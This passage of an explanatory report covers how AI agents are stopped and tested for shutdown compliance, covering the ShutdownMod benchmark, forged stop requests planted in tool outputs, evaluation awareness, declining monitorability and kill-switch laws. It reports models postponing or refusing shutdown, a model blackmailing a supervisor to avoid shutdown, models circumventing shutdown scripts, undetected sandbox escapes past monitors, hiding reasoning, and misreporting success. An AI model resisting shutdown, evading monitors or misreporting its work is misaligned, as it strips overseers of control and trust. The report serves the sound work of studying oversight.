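The difficulty of the test also depends on the agent being stopped. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent using an OpenAI model chose its own actions after the revocation. When the stop worked, the gateways refused all 31 requests that followed. When the order did not reach the gateways, the agent made 344 further requests, and 145 actions took effect. A more persistent agent might have tried many more routes after the first refusals, so a stop that blocked 31 requests from this agent might fail against a different agent.

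The tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. Khan measured how often models ask for an action that needs approval in the same turn as another action, the pattern that defeats the approval gate. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did this in 75 per cent of runs on a clean-up task and never on a transfer task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 34 per cent of runs on the transfer task and never on the clean-up task. A tester who used only one of these tasks would have missed the problem in one of the models. Lu warns that the agent may also behave differently if it notices the test.

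For these reasons, "below 5%" applies only to the mix of tasks and conditions that the tester used. It is also not a PFD as plant engineers use the term, because most of the faults that cause these failures are not random.

### Effects that no stop can reverse

Even the full procedure that Zhu and Wang propose only accounts for effects that have already crossed the boundary; it does not reverse them. Once the purchasing agent's scheduled job has sent its order, the company can ask the supplier to cancel it, but the supplier may refuse.

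The damage a slow stop allows depends on how fast the agent works. If the third sub-agent places an order every 20 seconds, it places 12 orders in its last four minutes. An agent that places one order a day could take an hour to stop and probably do no harm. The tester should count the irreversible actions taken between the stop command and the end of activity, and report that number beside the stop time.

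Simulated payments help with this count. If the tester presses Stop just before the agent submits a payment, it should not arrive. If the tester presses Stop just afterwards, the payment will arrive, and the tester checks whether the system recorded it. An unrecorded payment is dangerous because the agent may make it again after the restart.

Some harm can be repaired by other means, such as a refund or a restored backup, but developers rarely explain how. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agent systems and found recovery or rollback clearly present in only 2. Another 38 covered it partly, often without specifying which effects could be undone. The real proportion could be higher, because some of the artifacts were research papers on other subjects and the systems may have had unpublished controls. A contract can settle part of the remaining problem. *Law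 at the Speed of AI* proposes that the document revoking the agent's authority should also determine the legal position of anything the agent did afterwards, including the late order.

In Anthropic's incident with the malicious software package, stopping Claude Mythos 5 after it had published the package would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that ran it. Nor could a refund or contract have repaired all the damage.

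For actions like these, protection has to come before they take effect. Khan built a gate, separate from the agent framework, that holds each action until it has permission and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked every violation Khan had measured, in all six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each action. It works only if every action passes through it, which a tester would have to check by looking for other routes. It also cannot undo an action it let through just before the operator pressed Stop.

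## Testing whether a model stops when told

Some stop orders reach an agent only as a message that the model has to act on. If the engineer overseeing the migration agent has no Stop button and types "stop now" into a chat window, the work ends only if the model ends it. To test this kind of stop, an outside party has to measure shutdown compliance. *ShutdownMod* measured it in October 2026, with 63,000 trials on seven models.

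### Turning recorded work into a shutdown test

The team starts with a record of an agent at work, which contains the task, the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. It cuts the record off partway through, adds a shutdown request and gives the edited record to the model under test, so the model appears to be in the middle of the job. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's signature checked. If it issues a task command instead, the command does not run and the trial counts as non-compliant.

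The records come from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains problems from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains hard command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains developers' actual sessions with coding agents. The team took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and tried six requests at ten points in each. Because the method works on any record, testers can keep making new tests from recent work, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

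In simpler tests, a model that ignores an unexpected order to stop may be right to do so, because attackers can hide commands in the text that agents read from files, websites and tools (prompt injection). The signature in *ShutdownMod* addresses this ambiguity. A controller outside the agent's environment creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for each request and uses the private key to sign the request, the task's identifier and the time. The model's instructions already contain a short code that identifies the matching public key. If the model asks for a check, the controller verifies the signature and returns the result. An attacker without the private key could not produce a request that passes, or reuse one from a different task.

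The six requests give different reasons for stopping. The table shows how often the seven models together postponed, refused or carried on working:

| Scenario | What the request tells the agent | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | Stop now and do not continue | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Managerial intervention | A human overseer has ordered an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
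| Production incident | Another system is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | The scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Task cancellation | The team that requested the work has cancelled it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Token-budget warning | The agent has used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

These averages combine very different results. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5 per cent of production-incident requests but only 2.3 per cent of task cancellations. A vendor could make the same model look compliant or unreliable by choosing the wording of the test.

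The rate also depends on when in the task the model is interrupted. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 per cent near the start of a task to 2.9 per cent near the end, mostly because it called the request suspicious less often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent.

### How often the models stopped

Non-compliance was rare overall, and most of it came from three models:

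| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures do not cover newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and one model's results are weak evidence of how related models behave. In a smaller experiment without signatures, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44 per cent of trials, while its Opus 5 stopped every time.

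Grok had no non-compliant response in 3,000 trials on SWE-bench, but the trials all came from the same 50 tasks. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent if the trials were independent, and about 6 per cent if each task amounts to one trial. The right bound probably lies between the two.

The rates also leave out replies that neither stopped nor clearly continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench, the models failed to comply in 3.6 per cent of trials but registered a stop in only 90.3 per cent. In an emergency, an operator would care about all of the remaining 9.7 per cent, because the agent had not confirmed that it was stopping in any of those trials.

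This affects the comparison between runs with and without signatures. The published comparison counts unclear replies as non-compliant only in the runs without signatures, which makes the benefit of signing look larger than it was. The share of requests that produced a stop is a fairer measure. The last column shows a separate test, also without signatures, in which the team planted 32 false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read:

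| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 91.3% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 84.0% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 89.0% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
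| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 96.3% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

By this measure, signing the request still helped most models, especially Kimi, Qwen and Fable on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek stopped much less often on that benchmark when the request was signed, perhaps because the signed version required a stricter reply format. A fifth of its replies in those signed runs were neither a stop nor clear non-compliance.

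The planted requests show why a high stop rate is not enough. Gemini obeyed almost every genuine request but also 26 of the 32 false ones, so anyone able to add text to its input could probably have stopped its work. Qwen ignored every false request, but without signatures it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones on Terminal-Bench.

A signature on a stop request helps against forgeries only if the model checks it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped almost every time but asked for the signature to be checked in only 7 to 23 per cent of trials, depending on the collection. The scoring counts a stop as a success even if the model didn't ask for a check. The team planted false requests only in runs without signatures, so its results do not show how many forgeries the check would have caught. An outside tester should mix genuine and forged requests in the same series and report how often the model fails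 to stop for genuine requests and how often it stops for forged ones.

### Why agents carried on

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason given. On SWE-bench, 52 per cent gave no reason, 14 per cent described the work as nearly finished and 12 per cent put the task ahead of the order. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39 per cent, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those replies came from Qwen, and the model rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine.

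In some replies, the model misread the order to stop. After the token-budget warning, which included that order, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

Other non-compliant replies look more like mistakes in choosing a command than resistance. On SWE-chat, 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant replies accepted the order but used the command for postponing. For direct stop requests the share was 46 per cent, and almost all of the non-compliance with those requests came from Qwen. Qwen's 18 per cent failure rate on direct stops therefore probably overstates how often it resists stopping. A system that relies on the model's reply would still have failed to stop in these cases.

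Confirming the operator's authority did not always make a model comply. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed the signature. In one trial, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but still postponed it because it had not submitted its fix.

### Self-preservation or confusion

Earlier experiments had started an argument about why models fail to stop. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts this case and a larger experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and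 Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2 per cent.

Some readers took such results as signs of self-preservation. A team at Google DeepMind suspected confusion, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That second result is hard to explain by self-preservation, because a model trying to survive should have resisted more.

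Thorstad adds that the experiment covered one harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about catastrophic behaviour. It matters less to an operator who urgently needs to stop an agent, because a model can keep deleting records whether it misinterprets the instruction to stop or resists it.

The 2026 trials cover many more situations and give the model a way to confirm who is asking. Their results support neither side completely. In most cases, models stopped more often when the authority behind the order was clearer, which fits the confusion account. However, some models continued after confirming the order and explained that the task came first. The trials had no category for replies that expressed self-preservation, so such a reply would probably have been counted as "other". *ShutdownMod* also gave models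 only ordinary tasks and did not test models with harmful goals of their own, which might have stronger reasons to resist.

### What compliance can tell an outside party

If the only way to stop a system is to tell the model to stop, the stop can be no more reliable than the model's compliance rate. Compliance matters much less if operators can halt the system from outside the model, unless the model can disable that mechanism. Even with an outside stop, a compliant model may shut down more cleanly, for example by finishing a half-written record first.

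A trial that ends in "stop" shows only that the model gave the right reply, because the trials replayed records and had no live process to end or scheduled job to cancel. A tester of the migration agent would need to report this result separately from the result for stopping the agent from outside, because neither predicts the other.

The trials also start only when the stop request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. To look for this, a tester could put the stop mechanism inside the test environment and see whether the agent tampers with it, as Schlatter and colleagues did. Proofs that hold for every possible model output avoid the problem, but they cover only the software around the model.

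### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It could bias a shutdown test in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains for tests of behaviour generally. A model might behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The second possibility is more than theoretical, because the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had been told they were in a simulation.

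Many models recognise when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and in DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the seven models in the shutdown trials. It is less clear whether this recognition changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that similar changes had little effect on the answers of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download.

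What a model believes a test measures may affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A shutdown test could therefore make a model look less compliant than it is in real use.

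A newer model behaved much better when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

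A tester cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was aware of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test.

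*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. That decision was reasonable, and shutdown testers need to be able to withhold a verdict too. When a model appears to recognise what the tester wants, a perfect score should count as indeterminate.

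### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Findings that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026 suggest that test recognition is becoming harder to study. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well others can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that support monitorability are weakening in models tested before release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

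The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers asked them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

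In another experiment, the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

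Testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it carried on or whether it suspected a test, but a model that can solve a long problem without writing anything can probably also decide to carry on, or suspect a test, without writing it down. The sandbox result matters for stops that a monitor triggers. If the monitor misses an escape, it sends no stop order, and whether the model would have complied makes no difference.

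### Realistic records, silent monitoring and access to internals

One of the three main ways testers can reduce the effect of test recognition is to make the test look like ordinary work. In the shutdown trials, two other AI models rated how much each transcript resembled an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the shutdown exchange, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Genuine transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests resembled an evaluation about as much as real use did.

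That is encouraging, but the same sessions had scored only 0.43 before the shutdown exchange, so the request and reply made them look much more like tests. The raters were different models from the ones tested, so their scores do not measure what the tested models had recognised. Interrupting later in a session seemed to help, with average scores of 0.85 for early requests and 0.74 for late ones.

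OpenAI uses a related method called deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that real users had with an earlier one. OpenAI reports that the realistic context seems to make models significantly less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but the method can only reveal problems common enough to appear in current use. Emergency stop orders are presumably rare in users' conversations, so a tester would still have to insert them. An outside party would also need access to those conversations, which a developer may have good reasons to withhold.

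Silent monitoring avoids artificial scenes by observing the model during real work without telling it. Not telling the model seems to matter, since *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that every trained version of a model was more likely to call its situation a test when a cue indicated that someone was watching.

Monitoring real use can find behaviour that people did not try to provoke. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. But this evidence is available only after people have started using the model, and the monitors it depends on may be becoming less effective. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but acknowledges that this model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

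White-box checks examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Testers can look for patterns associated with recognising a test, or alter those patterns and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then took more misaligned actions. This suggests that its ordinary test results had been too favourable.

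This is the most direct of the three methods but also the hardest for an outsider to use. A customer who reaches a model over the internet sees only its replies, so the developer would have to grant access to the model's internals or run the check under supervision. Nobody can yet be sure that an adjustment removes all recognition, and changing a model's internal activity may also alter other behaviour.

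Shutdown has an advantage over most other subjects of testing because the tester can use a genuine order. During a supervised pilot, the operator could send real, signed stop orders at random moments in ordinary work and require the agent to obey them. Orders sent as drills could be identical to those sent in emergencies, so the model would have little basis for telling them apart. The drills would interrupt some work. Too few would give a weak result, but too many might lead the agent to treat stop orders as routine, and its behaviour in the pilot could then differ from its behaviour when such orders are rare.

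## Laws that require an off switch, and who checks that it works

Few laws require an AI system to have an off switch. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. Since the summer of 2026, US politicians have proposed going further. The proposals in Congress and California differ most in who would check the switch and when.

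### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu's office published is a draft dated 13 July. The draft gives most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

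The draft covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would also have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

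- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

Perez's summary of the introduced bill lists the same four abilities. The draft does not define "shut down" or set a time limit for it. If the migration agent's vendor stopped inference, the 3 a.m. job would still run because it is an ordinary script that needs no model. Whether "shut down" includes that job would depend on the Secretary's rule. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could state an end point, but their deadline is 90 days later than the rule's.

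A covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of incident count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
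- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these incidents counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or "other structured testing". That exception could exclude one of the incidents that prompted the bill. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. OpenAI could argue that the attack would not have been a covered incident. The government could reply that the agents had left the test once they reached the internet, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the question by stating that the exception does not apply to anything a system does outside its containment boundary.

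The government's emergency power depends on the same definition. The Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Evidence that an incident is about to happen would not be enough. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (automatically recorded data about its operation). It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify compliance through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

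This is the only check of a shutdown that the draft requires, and it comes after the company has reported success. The draft does not require anyone to test the switch before deployment, or at any time before an emergency, so the first real test of a company's switch could be during an emergency. The Secretary could write a test into the rule, or use the bill's powers to investigate and to subpoena documents, but would not have to do either.

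### Penalties and a month to make repairs

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so even the lower fine could exceed that. For a company with a hundred times that AI revenue, the maximum $20 million fine would equal what it earns from AI in about three and a half hours.

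Another clause weakens the incentive to test early. A technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company could discover during an emergency that its switch does not work, repair it within 30 days and not be in violation. A court might not accept that reading. Even so, a company that finds a fault by testing early has 30 days to fix it, a deadline it would not face if it never tested.

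The draft also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a stop mechanism could help someone defeat it. But customers and researchers would not learn how well a switch had worked, even after a government investigation. A fixation could protect the same details if only a hash of the record were published.

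The bill went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that it was still in committee on 15 September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### California's independent verification organisations

California has begun to regulate the people who would check an off switch, but it does not yet require one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) summarises two laws that Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets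 standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

An independent verification organisation is a new legal form. Under California's Senate Bill 813, the state certifies that an organisation has enough technical expertise to review AI systems objectively. The organisation then reviews systems and recommends ways to reduce the risks it finds. The federal bill has a government department do the checking instead. California's arrangement could draw on experts the state does not employ, but its quality will depend heavily on the certification criteria.

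Those criteria may not exist for some months. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish them. The agency has until 1 December 2027 to finish its preparations under the auditor law.

The order also told the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

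- requiring large developers to have a verification organisation on site for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, with a verification organisation checking its efficacy "on an ongoing basis"
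- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

Newsom's order did not require any company to build or test a switch. But the word "efficacy" in the order covers whether the switch works, a question the federal draft leaves until after an emergency. Ongoing checks also suit AI systems, whose configurations often change. However, a verifier could start after deployment and still satisfy the order's wording. To produce a fixation, the law would also have to require a measurement before the first run and specify who keeps the record.

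### What California's experts recommended

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its recommendations for companies include "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed". Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and outside parties would have to check the safety of companies' models "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment".

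Together, these recommendations would involve outsiders before deployment, which the federal draft does not do. But "verified" could mean anything from reading and approving the protocol to pressing the switch, timing the shutdown and looking for residual activity. Any bill based on the recommendations should state which it requires.

The November recommendations would also have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Newsom's September order had suggested verifying companies' safety documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. The change would make it harder for a developer to choose a verifier with undemanding standards.

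California has laws on verification and auditors, but an off switch, mandatory testing and the power to order a shutdown are only recommendations there. The state's main law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, took effect in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. Companies must report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. As Perez points out, the law gives nobody authority to interrupt the model.

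Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation to turn the recommendations into law. AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, considers one of them, AB 1, an improvement on Senate Bill 53 and expects it to pass in a similar form once its sponsors fix some technical problems. Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research.

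### Stop requirements already in force or enacted

The seven binding instruments that Perez found differ in who may order a stop and what has to stop:

| Law | Who may or must act | What stops | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A human overseer may interrupt; the company using the system must suspend use | A high-risk AI system | The overseer's judgement, or reason to think the system poses a risk |
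| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown | A running system or service | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | Possibly the service | A finding that the company breached its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies may require them to | A running system | A serious incident |
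| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Providers must act, and regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation |
| China, human-like AI rules (2026) | Providers must act, and regulators may order a stop | The service, or some of its functions | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours | One licensee's use | The licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer label AI content |

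Korea's informatization law obliges anyone who receives an emergency shutdown request to comply unless they have good cause not to. But the law only allows the minister to recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a government agency could order a company to activate a function it never built.

The EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to build the off switch. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Before selling the system, the provider must describe its oversight measures in the technical documentation. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment itself, so the system can be sold without anyone outside the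 company having tested the stop button.

Perez adds that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the button. Authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the model and is the only party able to stop it.

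California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of covered models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. Operators of computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, two years before he issued an order requesting recommendations on a kill switch.

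Even that bill would not have covered everything an agent does. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Neither the laws in force nor the AI Kill Switch Act addresses the servers, the processors or the power supply. None of the forty instruments provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once, although its work may continue at one after someone stops it at another.

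### What companies promise

Company policies add little. Perez finds that none of the four company frameworks in the survey requires a developer to build a way to stop a running model. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's provides for halting further development at a critical level of capability until suitable safeguards are specified.

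OpenAI had to apply its policy in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Development continued, so this was more a change to the model's containment than a shutdown.

Microsoft's 2022 standard for responsible AI comes closest to requiring a measurement. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back and turn off features, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint. That duration is close to a stop time, but the standard presupposes that the system can already be stopped, and Microsoft's own developers write the description.

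Federal policy also relies on voluntary action. An executive order in June 2026 directed officials to design a scheme in which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. The order forbids using that provision to require government approval of new models. In September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord recommending internal controls and an independent external auditor. According to Perez, the accord contains nothing about halting an AI system.

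### Whether the law should require a switch

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' announcement that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that a working switch would help companies because customers would trust them with more important work.

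If off switches were good for business, companies might build and test them without a law. But Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies might not use a switch even if they had one, because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs. Customers may still reward a company for advertising a switch, even if it avoids the cost of interrupting its service to test it. A law that required companies to test their switches, rather than just have them, would make every competitor bear that cost.

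Perez's study of past incidents suggests that lacking the authority to stop an AI system and lacking the technical ability to do so are separate problems. Two language models classified 1,213 reports of AI harm, and Perez settled some of the disputed cases. In about 80 per cent of the reports, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

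For agentic systems the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that a power to order shutdowns would help least with agents unless the switch also worked. The evidence is thin, because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Perez also warns that the ratings of each system's autonomy are among the least reliable in the data.

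### False assurance

Some critics worry that a legal requirement would make people trust switches that do not work. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that it is "reductive" to speak of "a single kill switch" for a complex web of connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says they will fail unless a company has decided in advance how to respond.

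Supporters of verification can answer that false assurance is a reason to test the switch. Becerra takes this view, saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". This is a good answer to the claim that a switch may exist only on paper, but a weaker one to Baker, because customers could mistake a certificate based on testing one component for a guarantee about the whole system. A law could reduce that danger by requiring each certificate to state the end point, configuration and conditions of the test.

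Vermeer says that cutting the electricity locally is "probably technically trivial" when a company controls the servers, but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

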